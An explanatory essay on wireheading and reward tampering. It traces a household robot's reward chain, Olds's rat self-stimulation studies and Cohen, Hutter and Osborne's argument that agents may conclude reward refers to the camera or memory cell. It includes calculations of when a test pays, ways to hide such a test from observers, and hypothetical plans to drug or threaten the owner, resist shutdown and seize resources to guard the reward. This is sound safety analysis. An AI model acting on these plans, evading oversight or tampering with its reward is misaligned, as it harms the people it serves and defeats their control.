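# Reward buttons and wireheading: what a reward signal refers to from the agent's point of view

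## Reward, the button and the chain of causes between them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a program learns how to act from a number called the reward signal, which it receives along the way. The agent's learning or planning algorithm uses this number as the measure of success. Designers choose what the number should track, such as points in a game or a person's approval. An agent is wireheading when it raises the number by acting on the process that delivers it and neglects what the number was meant to track. This possibility raises a more general puzzle, familiar to philosophers from other settings, about how the receiver of a signal could work out what the signal is about.

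One example is a household robot that tidies, vacuums and washes up. Its owner watches it and presses a button on the wall when she is pleased. A wire runs from the button to the computer that controls the robot, where a press sets a memory cell to 1; otherwise the cell holds 0. The robot's software reads the cell every second and treats its value as reward.

A clean kitchen leads to a 1 in the robot's memory cell through several steps. The owner sees the clean dishes, feels satisfied and decides to press the button. The press closes the button's contacts, current flows through the wire, and the cell changes. The person, button, wire and memory cell carry the signal to the robot and together form the reward channel. Ordinarily, a 1 in the cell goes with a press, a satisfied owner and a clean kitchen. But any step can happen without the one before it, or fail to follow it. The owner may like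 a kitchen that only looks clean. She may be pleased and forget to press, or press out of politeness because a guest is watching. The cat may step on the button, or damp may short the wire.

Textbooks leave most of this out. In the usual formalism, reward simply comes "from the environment". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways machine learning systems could cause accidents, says that people seldom take this idea literally, but that it is literally true. Even the score in a board game "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough freedom of action could gain access to that place.

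### Learning from reward

Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, describes the agent as what chooses actions, and the environment as everything that the agent interacts with and cannot change at will. The environment often includes parts of the agent's own body. On this description, the robot's memory cell also belongs to the environment, although it is inside the robot's computer. At each step the agent gets an observation (for the robot, a camera image), takes an action, and receives a reward. A policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed so far.

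The agent's objective is the sum of rewards over time, R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ, where the planning horizon m is the number of steps counted. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the sum becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. The horizon strongly affects whether the agent would give up button presses now for more reward later. A robot that counts only the next minute gains nothing from a project that takes an hour to produce reward, but one that counts the next year could give up a whole day of presses for something that yields a reward of 1 every second afterwards.

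Since only the total reward matters, an action can be worth taking even if it brings no reward itself. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is the reward, and grinding the beans has expected value only because it leads to drinking the coffee. Likewise, fetching the mop has expected value only because it leads to the owner pressing the button.

An agent can learn such values in two ways. Model-free learning, which Haas associates with habit, keeps something like a score for each action in each situation and adjusts it according to what follows. One common method, temporal-difference learning, compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, the method lowers Monday's estimate at once. A robot that learns this way washes up more often once button presses have followed washing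 up, and it can do this without representing the owner or the button.

Model-based learning adds a world model, which the agent learns and uses to predict how its actions will change what happens and what it observes. The agent searches through sequences of actions and takes the one with the highest expected total reward. With a good enough world model, the robot could predict, without ever having tried it, that pressing the button with a broom handle produces 1s. If it learned only by habit, it would have to hit the button by accident and receive a 1 before it could begin to form the habit of pressing it.

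Planners also need a way to handle uncertainty. In the Bayesian version, which much of the theory assumes, the agent starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis, and revises it into a posterior after each observation. Suppose the owner likes the washing-up done either before breakfast or after dinner, and the robot starts at 50% for each. After an early wash, she presses the button with probability 0.8 if she prefers mornings and 0.2 if she prefers evenings. The robot washes up early and gets a press. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the press under that hypothesis, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, and rescales the results to 80% and 20%. A second press after an early wash raises the morning hypothesis to about 94%. If a press were equally probable under both hypotheses, the robot would stay at 50% however many presses it received.

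### Three things called reward

People use the word "reward" for what the designer wants, for the rule that scores it, and for the number the agent receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls these the intended reward, the implemented reward function and the observed reward. A reward function R takes the state of the world Sₜ at step t and has adjustable settings Θ. The observed reward, R(Sₜ; Θₜ), uses the settings in force at that step. The intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ′), uses the settings that would match the task (the prime simplifies the paper's symbol). A standard agent maximises the sum of observed rewards, which it can do by improving the state of the world and possibly also by changing Θₜ.

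The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is d times the number of diamonds there plus r times the number of rocks. The designer wants d = +1 and r = −1, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. One square represents the user, and visiting it corrects the settings. Two other squares flip d and r between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on them. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both d and r to +1 and then push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

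The household robot's reward function (the rule that turns information about the world into the reward signal) is mostly its owner. She looks at the kitchen and decides whether to press the button, and the circuit copies the result. There is hardly any program to rewrite, so changing the reward function would mostly mean changing a person. In many systems, a trained program takes the owner's place, because good reward functions are hard to write by hand and designers often train them from human feedback, as Everitt and colleagues note.

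Haas finds the origin of reward unproblematic in machine learning, since the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve. Animals have no such designer. She draws on what the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward, in which nothing outside an animal awards it points, so the animal has to infer for itself what a sensation such as the taste of an apple is worth. The robot seems to fall between the two cases. Somebody is sending it a message, but the message reaches it as 0s and 1s in a cell, and the robot has to infer what they represent.

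### The rats and the word

The experiment that gave wireheading its name also began with a person holding a button. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, implanted an electrode in a rat's brain, let the rat loose in a large box, and pressed a hand-held button that sent current through the electrode for a quarter of a second. According to Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999), the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. Olds soon drew it from one corner to another within five minutes by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock. He liked to act out the moment when a rat stopped, took two steps back and peered up at him, as if it had no idea what it had just done but meant to do it again. Any learner that receives a reward signal is in a similar position, because the signal doesn't show which action produced it.

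So far the experimenter had used the button to instruct the rat, as the robot's owner does, but then the rat got a lever to stimulate itself. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery. In Olds's account, which Thompson reprints, the first rat with a lever stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. In another test, Olds put a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours into a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the current available halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and never went on to the food.

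Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported the figures that made the work famous. Some rats pressed the lever as often as 7,000 times an hour. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next lever, enduring more painful foot shocks than hungry rats would bear for food. Rats also learned to run a maze for the current, so the behavior was more than a reflex caused by confinement in a small box. Their time on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth, even though they had received no stimulation earlier that day.

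The popular account, in which the rats forget to eat and sleep, is somewhat exaggerated. It best fits rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, but even one of those, in Olds's work, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept before starting again. Some electrode placements did produce satiation. A rat with an electrode farther forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day.

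The word came later, from science fiction. Larry Niven's stories, from 1969 on, have "wireheads" who are addicted to a current in the brain, and writers on AI borrowed the term. The comparison with machines has an obvious limit: an experimenter had wired the rat and put the lever within its reach, and no rat planned its way to an electrode. (Whether artificial agents that learn from reward come to want reward at all is a matter of dispute.)

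The meaning of "wireheading" has shifted since then. Amodei and colleagues use the term only for cases in which an agent tampers with the physical implementation of its reward, and treat it as one form of a wider problem, reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with that program's output. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* limits it to direct tampering with the signal on its way into the learning algorithm. A commenter on the post prefers to use it for any interference with the chain of causes.

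*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) uses "wireheading" to mean any manipulation of the measurement process, and applies the term to small language models that grade their own work. When a model's own grade was its reward, the reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Self-grading is a slightly odd case of tampering, because the experimenters had in effect given the model control of its reward. Still, the broad sense of wireheading, acting on the process that delivers reward instead of on what the reward is meant to measure, is the most useful one here because the household robot could interfere with that process at so many points.

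### Four ways to an unearned reward

The forum post's four-way division, applied to the robot, looks like this.

| | What the agent changes | With the robot and the button | Another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The world, in a way that scores well and that nobody wanted; the reward channel stays as it was | The owner presses for every mess she sees mopped up, so the robot spills coffee and mops it up | A cleaning robot whose reward counts bleach used pours bleach down the drain |
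| Tampering with the function's inputs | The information that the rule works from | The robot sweeps dirt under the rug and the owner sees a clean floor | A self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived |
| Tampering with the function | The rule itself | The robot drugs or threatens the owner, who then presses whatever the state of the house | An agent replaces its reward function through a software update of its own design |
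| Tampering with the signal | The number, after the rule has done its work | The robot presses the button, shorts the wire or overwrites the memory cell | A rat works the lever that sends current to its brain |

Deceiving the owner and drugging her are both feedback tampering, because the robot influences the person who gives the reward and her presses stop tracking what they should. (Everitt and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for influence on how people train or update a reward function.) Unlike the rest, specification gaming needs no access to the channel, so even a program sealed inside a computer game can do it. An agent can tamper with the function or the signal only if its own reward machinery is part of the world it can affect. For tampering with inputs, it is enough that the reward function receives information about only part of what is going on.

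The boundaries are less firm than a table suggests. Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a special kind of gaming, and they need a threshold to identify it, because a robot that merely turns its head also changes what its camera shows. They say tampering begins when the agent pushes the relation between the world and the observation outside its intended range. Similarly, they say that nothing in the mathematics of the grid marks two of its squares as "the reward function". Somebody has to interpret them that way and to have assumed that the agent would leave them alone.

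This seems right, but it means that the lines between the rows depend on what the designer intended, which the robot does not observe. Amodei and colleagues write that, from the point of view of an agent that finds a flaw in its reward program, the flaw is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". The robot has a record of its actions, its camera images and the contents of one memory cell. It can explain the 1s in that cell by something far up the chain, such as the state of the kitchen (a distal model), or by something closer, such as the button (a proximal model). Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) conclude in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an idealised agent in this position "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the referent is the thing a signal is about. The owner meant the reward to be about the kitchen, but the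 robot may take it to be about any link between the kitchen and the memory cell.

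## Why an agent's data cannot settle what its reward is about

Replacing the household robot's fallible owner with a perfect judge would not settle what a button press means. Cohen and colleagues give their agent such a judge, and the ambiguity remains. Under a few assumptions, the agent resolves it in a way its designers would hate.

### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Nobody knows how to build such a box. Michael Cohen explained on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that he used it to set aside the worry that any real report on the world might be flawed. The designers want an agent that makes the world better, so they show it the number, let it learn how its actions change the number,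 and have it choose the actions that raise the number.

To get the number to the agent, the designers point a camera at the box. A character-recognition program turns the image into a number, and a wire carries it to the agent's computer, where the learning algorithm treats it as reward. Replacing the box with economic data from the internet would make no real difference, because some physical system would still have to carry the data.

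Typing in the goal instead of using reward may not avoid this problem. Cohen says that an agent's program chooses actions from a record of past actions and observations, and that he has seen no convincing way to turn a sentence like "make the world better" into a program that does what the sentence means, though he doesn't think it impossible. His argument is a little dated, since people now give language-model agents their goals in plain text every day. But developers commonly use reward to train those models to follow instructions, so the same question comes up in training.

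Once the agent has a long record of actions, camera images and rewards, at least two explanations fit it. On the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and on the proximal model, it is the number in the camera image. (Cohen took the terms from a philosophical problem about how a mental state can be about a distant object.) As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict the same reward at every step. Other models fit too, such as one on which the reward is the number in the wire or the value in a memory cell.

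All of these models predict the number the agent will receive, and their predictions differ only in circumstances that have not come up yet. This difference matters because a planner also considers actions it has never tried. If the distal model is right, the agent can get more reward only by improving the world, but if the proximal model is right, it could get just as much with far less work by using a card with a 1 written on it.

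When one of the podcast's hosts asked where the reward was coming from, Cohen answered that both models are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. The designers had the box in mind, but the agent's record would be the same if they had meant the camera. This is also why Cohen dislikes calling the problem "specification gaming". The term suggests that more careful designers could have specified the reward correctly, but the designers of the box already did.

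### What a card can refute

The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. Here is what three of the models predict while the box shows 0.6.

| What happens | Reward is the number on the box | Reward is what the camera sees | Reward is what the memory cell holds | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing interferes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
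| A card showing 1 blocks the camera's view | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fault in the wire changes the number to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The card refutes the distal model. To refute the camera model in favour of the box, the reward would have to match the box's number while the camera recorded something else, which can't happen while the camera is the number's only route to the agent. The designers could add another route by reading the box themselves and typing its number into the computer while the card is up. The camera model would then fail, but the memory-cell model would survive, because the reward would still match what the computer received and stored.

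Wherever the chain breaks, the reward follows the part still connected to the agent, and every model that ties reward to something beyond the break fails. The chain cannot break after its last link, because the value there is the number the algorithm uses as reward. Cohen and colleagues make this point when they write that an agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that".

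The link between the button and a clean kitchen can also break by accident. If the cat steps on the household robot's button while the kitchen is filthy, and the robot receives a 1, the accident gives the robot the same evidence as a deliberate experiment. The owner would object that this press didn't count, and she could say that reward is still about the kitchen and the cat merely corrupted it.

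The distal model can still serve as an account of what reward means if reward is taken to be about the kitchen except when something else presses the button. But that model predicts exactly the same 1s as a model about the button, so a planner that maximises the 1s will act identically on either. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen says he uses "reward" for whatever the agent should be maximising. In his terms, the agent wonders whether reward is what the supervisor hopes for or the physical signal. The card shows only what the signal will do, so the agent can treat the result as an answer to that question only if its goal is to predict and maximise the signal.

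No experience could show that the owner is right about the cat, either, unless the robot already knows something about how errors arise. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a result of this kind. In its model, a corruption function turns the true (or intended) reward into the observed one, and it can work differently in each state of the world. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot might guess that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but on another hypothesis the cake reward is false and the robot should have stayed in the shower.

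The proof pairs every hypothesis with its mirror image. If the true reward of a state is 0.9 on one hypothesis, it is 0.1 on the other, and the mirror hypothesis also reverses the corruption so that the observed rewards are the same. A policy that would earn 90 units of true reward over 100 steps on one hypothesis would earn 10 on the other, and the agent cannot tell from its observations which hypothesis is correct. So if every possible corruption is allowed, the worst-case shortfall of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The paper calls this unsurprising, since allowing every corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward, and takes it as a reason to state exactly what one assumes about that connection.

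### A thousand observations and one card

A Bayesian version of the example shows how fast the agent's opinion changes. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write Bayes' rule for an agent with many world-models, each labelled ν, roughly like this:

w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × ν(o₁r₁ | a₁) × ν(o₂r₂ | h₁a₂) × …

A model ν has a prior weight w(ν). Its weight after the history h, w(ν | h), is proportional to the prior weight multiplied by one probability for each step in the history. This is the probability the model assigned to the agent's observation (o) and reward (r) at that step, given its action (a) and everything before. To compare two models, the agent divides one product by the other.

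Suppose the agent starts with odds of 10 to 1 for the distal model, which gives the proximal model a probability of about 9%. It then works for a thousand steps with nothing between the box and the camera. At each step, both models assign the same probability to the reward it receives, so the odds are multiplied by 1. They are still 10 to 1 after a thousand steps, and would be after a million more. Occasional misreadings of the digits don't change the odds either, provided that both models allow for them equally.

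Now the agent holds up a card that shows 1 while the box shows 0.6. Suppose the equipment has a 1% chance of delivering the wrong one of these two numbers. The agent receives a 1, which had a probability of 99% under the proximal model and 1% under the distal model. The weights become 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the distal model and 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 for the proximal model, so the probability of the proximal model rises from about 9% to about 91%. A second card with the same result would raise it to 99.9%.

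If the reward had been 0.6, the odds would have moved to 990 to 1 in favour of the distal model. The agent doesn't know the result beforehand, and given its own odds, it should expect the distal model to pass. But because of the wiring, the reward follows the card 99 times out of 100.

A few results like these can overcome a strong initial bias against the proximal model. Suppose the odds against it are a million to one. Each result multiplies the odds in its favour by 99, so three results make the two models almost equally likely, and a fourth raises the proximal model's probability to about 99%. The agent doesn't have to arrange any of these results; four unrelated accidents with the camera would be enough, if the chance of a misreading is independent each time.

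### When the test is worth its cost

An agent with odds of 10 to 1 for the distal model thinks that the card will probably achieve nothing, so it may not seem worth the trouble. Suppose that ordinary work earns it a reward of 0.6 per step. The test takes one step and costs that step's whole reward. If the proximal model turns out to be right, the agent can leave the card in place and collect 1 at every later step, a gain of 0.4 each time. If the distal model is right, the agent goes back to work. With p for the probability of the proximal model and m for the number of steps that the agent counts, and leaving misreadings aside, the expected totals are:

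- without the test, 0.6m
- with the test, (m − 1) × (0.6 + 0.4p)

The test is worth running when 0.4p × (m − 1) is greater than 0.6, or equivalently when m − 1 is greater than 1.5/p. At a prior of 1 in 11, 1.5/p is 16.5, so the test is worth running for 18 steps or more. The last column of the table assumes one step per second, the rate at which the household robot reads its memory cell.

| Prior for the proximal model | Steps before the test pays | At one step per second |
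|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 18 | 18 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,500 | 25 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 1.5 million | 17 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 1.5 billion | 48 years |

An agent with a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon tests when γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 1.5/p, where p is its prior. This means γ must be above about 0.943 if the prior is 1 in 11, and above about 0.9999993 if it is one in a million.

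The agent may lose less than 0.6 by running the test. On the distal model, the box still shows 0.6 when the camera is covered, so the agent loses only what it could have achieved in that time. But an agent that is already doing well has less to gain from the test. If ordinary work earned 0.99 per step, and the test used up one such step, the agent with a prior of 1 in 11 would need a horizon of about 1,100 steps for the test to be worthwhile.

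Cohen makes the same point without the arithmetic. An agent should test which hypothesis is correct if the two are comparably plausible, the test would sacrifice little reward and the agent will be acting for a long time. It shouldn't bother if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and it cares only about its next five rewards. In his forum comment, Cohen adds that a long-lived agent would probably try wireheading "just in case", even if the intended interpretation is quite a bit more plausible.

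### Whether an agent would think of the camera

All this relies on four assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents. (Cohen and colleagues make two more, about whether an agent could secure its reward against people and whether people could stop it.)

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it takes into account the value of finding things out.
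3. It has no large prior bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the models cheaply.

For the first of these, Cohen describes an imaginary agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do really well, it has to spend the first few runs of each game working out what might earn points, and the rest earning them. He grants that an agent with one narrow task could manage without this, because training could build in the right behaviour. The University of Oxford's account of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, quotes his reason for thinking the camera would be among the hypotheses: if people can work out some possible answers, a very advanced agent should notice them too.

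When the paper came out in 2022, this was a guess about machines that didn't exist. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) now tests the general ability fairly directly, using a set of small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to learn by playing how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays.

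The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from turn to turn, the Japanese outlet ASCII reported in *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. It also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, which is relevant to how many actions experiments take. Some of this progress may come from practice with this kind of game. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 could state the hidden rules of familiar puzzles before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in less familiar ways.

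So the assumption that advanced agents will form good hypotheses about unstated goals looks much more plausible than it did in 2022. Applying the evidence from games to the camera is still an extrapolation, because the games are closed worlds in which no player can reach the computer that keeps the score.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its experience had fitted both goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, and it had settled on the second. Cohen sees this as bad hypothesis testing, which he expects to limit what such agents can do. A better agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible and then correct itself. But he suspects that in some of these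 experiments the agent received no reward after training and so could not have corrected itself.

The assumption about rational planning follows from the theory of ideal agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable environment, may explore just to gain information, because it cares about future reward. But Cohen calls this an assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it. The pessimistic agent in his paper with Hutter judges every plan by the worst outcome among its more probable world-models. As long as the distal model is one of these, the agent treats the card as a way to lose 0.6 and gain nothing. Cohen had to design this agent deliberately, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that value information.

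### How much bias is enough

A chess program illustrates the conditions under which the argument fails. It could model its reward as coming from winning at chess, or it could suppose that a computer on Earth is simulating the game and that it gets reward when this computer registers a win. Cohen considers the second model so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it. Testing it would also be very hard, because the program can only move pieces and would have to use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching. And if the program plans only to the end of the current game, it has perhaps a hundred moves to make up for the reward it gives up by testing, whereas with a prior of one in a million it would need 1.5 million moves.

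The household robot has no such protection. It has to understand floors, cupboards, people and electrical appliances to do its job, and the button is one more object in the room. Cohen makes the general point that once a task requires an agent to understand computers and cameras, the model in which its reward depends on what a camera sees is no longer hard to represent.

Some idealised agents halve a model's prior for each additional bit needed to describe it. With such a prior, odds of a million to one correspond to about 20 extra bits. An agent that acts once a second and has a horizon of ten years would refrain from testing only if its prior for the proximal model were below about one in 210 million, which corresponds to 28 extra bits. Twenty-eight bits is not many for an agent that already has concepts for "camera" and "memory cell".

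Knowledge of computing may even reverse the bias. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent that understood how reinforcement learning runs on its own computer would see that all its past successes had a common cause, which was a high value being written to a memory location. It could work this out without tampering with anything during training. The paper compares the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish, then grows into a grizzly and realises it can take the fish. For an agent that takes maximising reward seriously, the paper calls tampering the uniquely correct way to generalise. The past rewards alone can't support this claim, because they fit the distal model equally well. The agent's knowledge of how its own program works could support it, by acting like a prior in favour of the memory location.

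Designers could try to build in a bias in the other direction. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), for example, penalises world-models that use more memory, so that an agent will dismiss certain models of how its reward depends on the outside world. Nobody chooses the prior in this way for an agent produced by ordinary training, and there is no obvious place to look it up, so the absence of a bias is the hardest of the four assumptions to check. The Conversation's summary for general readers, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, says that the agent must lack "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world. Whether trained systems lack them is an empirical question.

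### Marking some rewards as not real

One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards are not real. Cohen replied that people would have to tell it through some physical signal. Suppose they press a cancel button whenever the paper is up, and the agent's program ignores the reward for those steps. The distal model still fits the data. The simple camera model may not, but a slightly longer model does, in which reward is the number that the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the cancel button.

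The new model and the distal model agree on all of the training data, marked and unmarked. They make different predictions only when something blocks the camera and nobody cancels the reward. The agent could create that situation with a card and an unattended button, and the result would again contradict the distal model. The household robot's owner might press the reward button with a broom handle and flip a switch that means "this one doesn't count". The robot could then consider the model that reward is a button press while the switch is off.

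The markings do make the proximal model longer. Cohen allows that designers might add enough such complications to give an agent a huge bias against every proximal model, and he would like people to investigate this. The plan seems fragile, though, because each exception has to lengthen the proximal model without lengthening the distal one, and an agent with a general concept of "the number that actually counts" could cover all the exceptions in a single phrase.

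### What an experiment costs

Cohen considers it very likely that the agent can experiment with little sacrifice, because an agent acting in the real world has many actions available and a highly intelligent one can usually find a suitable test. Accidents make this assumption even less demanding, since a reflection on the lens, a cat or a loose wire gives the agent the same information without an experiment.

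The card example leaves out the possibility that people may object. Suppose someone notices the test with probability q and switches the agent off, after which it receives no more reward. The loss from being switched off grows with the horizon, so a longer horizon can't outweigh it. Even with an endless future, the agent with a prior of 1 in 11 should go ahead only if q is below 5.7%. With a prior of 1 in a million, q would have to be below 1 in 1.5 million.

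People who watch an agent closely can therefore discourage it from running the test, especially if it already strongly favours the distal model, but only if they would notice the test. The agent can learn as much by holding a card in front of a lens for one second at three in the morning as by leaving it there all day, and it could pass off the brief test as an accident while dusting.

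## What the agent does under each interpretation, from pleasing people to drugging them

Suppose the household robot is sure which link in the chain its reward depends on, plans years ahead, and knows enough about people and wiring to predict the effects of its actions. Its best plan then depends on which link it has settled on.

| What reward depends on | The robot's best plan | What the owner is to the robot |
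|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | Clean the kitchen and keep it clean | A source of dirty dishes |
| The owner's feeling of satisfaction | Produce the feeling by the cheapest reliable means, which may be a clean kitchen or a drug | A brain to keep alive and content |
| The owner's decision to press | Persuade, trick, bribe or threaten her into pressing, again and again | Someone who has to decide, happily or not |
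| The closing of the button's contacts | Press the button with a broom handle, or tape it down | Someone who might remove the tape |
| The current in the wire | Connect a battery to the wire behind the button | Someone who might find the battery |
| The value in the memory cell | Write a 1 to the cell and stop anything from overwriting it | Someone who might replace the computer |

The kitchen model leads to the most welcome behaviour, but a robot that cares only about the kitchen might do well to lock its owner out, because people make kitchens dirty. Cohen's magic box avoids this problem because its number covers everything that makes the world good. But he added on Hear This Idea that even an agent that maximised this number might seek power to make sure everything goes well.

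Cleaning is one way to satisfy the owner, but not a very reliable one. She may come home with toothache and not care about the dishes. If cleaning keeps her satisfied 60% of the time and a drug in her coffee would keep her satisfied all the time, the drug is the better plan, as long as nobody finds out. Cohen suggests that a satisfaction model could restrain an agent, since people might not be satisfied if it took over the world to keep them that way. But this works only while people know what the agent has done and can still mind, and the right drug could stop them from doing either.

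The owner can decide to press the button without being satisfied. The robot could tell her that the boiler will explode unless she presses the button every minute. She would be frightened and exhausted, but the robot would lose no reward as long as she kept pressing. If the robot thinks that reward depends on the button being pressed, or on anything that happens after that, it no longer needs her.

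A robot that has settled on a link too far up the chain may discover its mistake by acting on it. Suppose it drugs its owner, leaving her blissful but too drowsy to get up and press the button. The robot then receives 0s, which are evidence against the satisfaction model, just as the card in front of the camera gave evidence against the box model. It might next try a drug that makes her want to press the button.

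### Why drugging is not a misunderstanding

The robot in the table that drugs its owner knows what it is giving her. It may predict quite accurately that she would be horrified, and hide the pills for that reason. Its behavior is therefore not a misunderstanding that more information could clear up. By contrast, a robot that gave her sleeping pills because it believed they were vitamins would stop once it read the label.

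If reward refers to a state of the owner's brain, such as satisfaction, the robot obtains real reward by giving her a drug that produces that state. If reward refers to her decision to press the button, a decision made under the influence of a drug or a threat still counts. The owner cares why she is satisfied, but neither definition of reward includes the reason.

She could reply that she meant satisfaction with the house as it really is. That is reasonable, but it is another hypothesis about what the reward refers to. If she pressed the button even once while tipsy in a filthy kitchen, that would count against it, just as the cat's press counted against the hypothesis that the reward refers to the state of the kitchen.

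*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI that tricks a tester whose job is to press a button when the AI behaves well. Tricking the tester into pressing it looks like a clear case of wireheading, unless the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the developers want out of the way. The software and its behaviour are the same in that case, but the trick does what the developers wanted. Armstrong's related post *Defining AI wireheading* adds the case of a contest for the highest score, where the measurement may itself be the true goal.

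The owner could check every step of the robot's reasoning about drugs, brains and buttons and find no mistake. She objects because the robot's reward refers to something other than what she had in mind. Teaching the robot more about drugs wouldn't change that, and would only help it choose a more effective drug.

### What is left to do once the reward is 1

One might expect a robot that has taped down its button to stop there, and an agent in an early demonstration did. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) puts a simplified version of the ideal agent AIXI into a small maze that runs in a web browser. The maze contains a dispenser that gives reward and a blue square that lets the agent modify its own sensors, so that every later observation comes with the largest reward the software can safely represent, about 10¹⁶.

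At first the agent explores the maze in search of the dispenser. When the blue square comes within its planning horizon of six steps, it abandons the search and heads straight there. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action gives the same maximum reward. The agent chose the blue square before stepping on it, so it must already have had a model of what the square did. The demonstration therefore shows how an agent plans to seize its reward, but doesn't explain how it would discover that this was possible.

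Agents that learn by trial and error can also neglect a task that the best plan would include. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with extra reward for relieving simulated needs. Some of the agents also had an action that reset all their needs at once. Relieving needs could earn at most 0.75 reward in total per attempt, and in every layout that Metoyer checked, a route to the goal earned more. An ideal planner would reset its needs once or twice and still go through the door.

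The behaviour of the agents with the reset action stayed close to random, and they learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. When Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents with the action learned the task in every run. The plans in the table are therefore a guide to what a capable planner would do, and a weaker learner may do worse even as measured by its own reward.

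Nobody in the maze can switch the agent off, and the agent's reward stays at the maximum whatever happens. In an ordinary house, a reward of 1 today doesn't guarantee a reward of 1 tomorrow, because the owner may unplug the agent, a technician may replace the memory cell, or the house may burn down.

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested that Cohen's agent could seal itself in with its camera and its pieces of paper. Cohen asked what it would do if a comet came. An agent that only maximises reward doesn't share people's sense that using energy is bad in itself, unless someone builds it in. In his example, the agent would act to raise its probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure meant no reward for the whole million years, this would gain the agent almost eleven months of maximal reward on average.

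To protect a memory cell, the agent therefore has to act on the outside world. Its computer needs electricity and spare parts, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that securing them may mean controlling much of human society and its infrastructure. Cohen imagines the agent using all the energy it can get to fortify the process that provides its reward, while people want some of that energy to grow food. In the University of Oxford's account of the research, the agent leaves them none. This conclusion assumes that the agent values rewards far into the future, because an agent that counts only its next five rewards has no reason to guard against distant threats such as comets.

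### The objection that the agent would simply edit its memory

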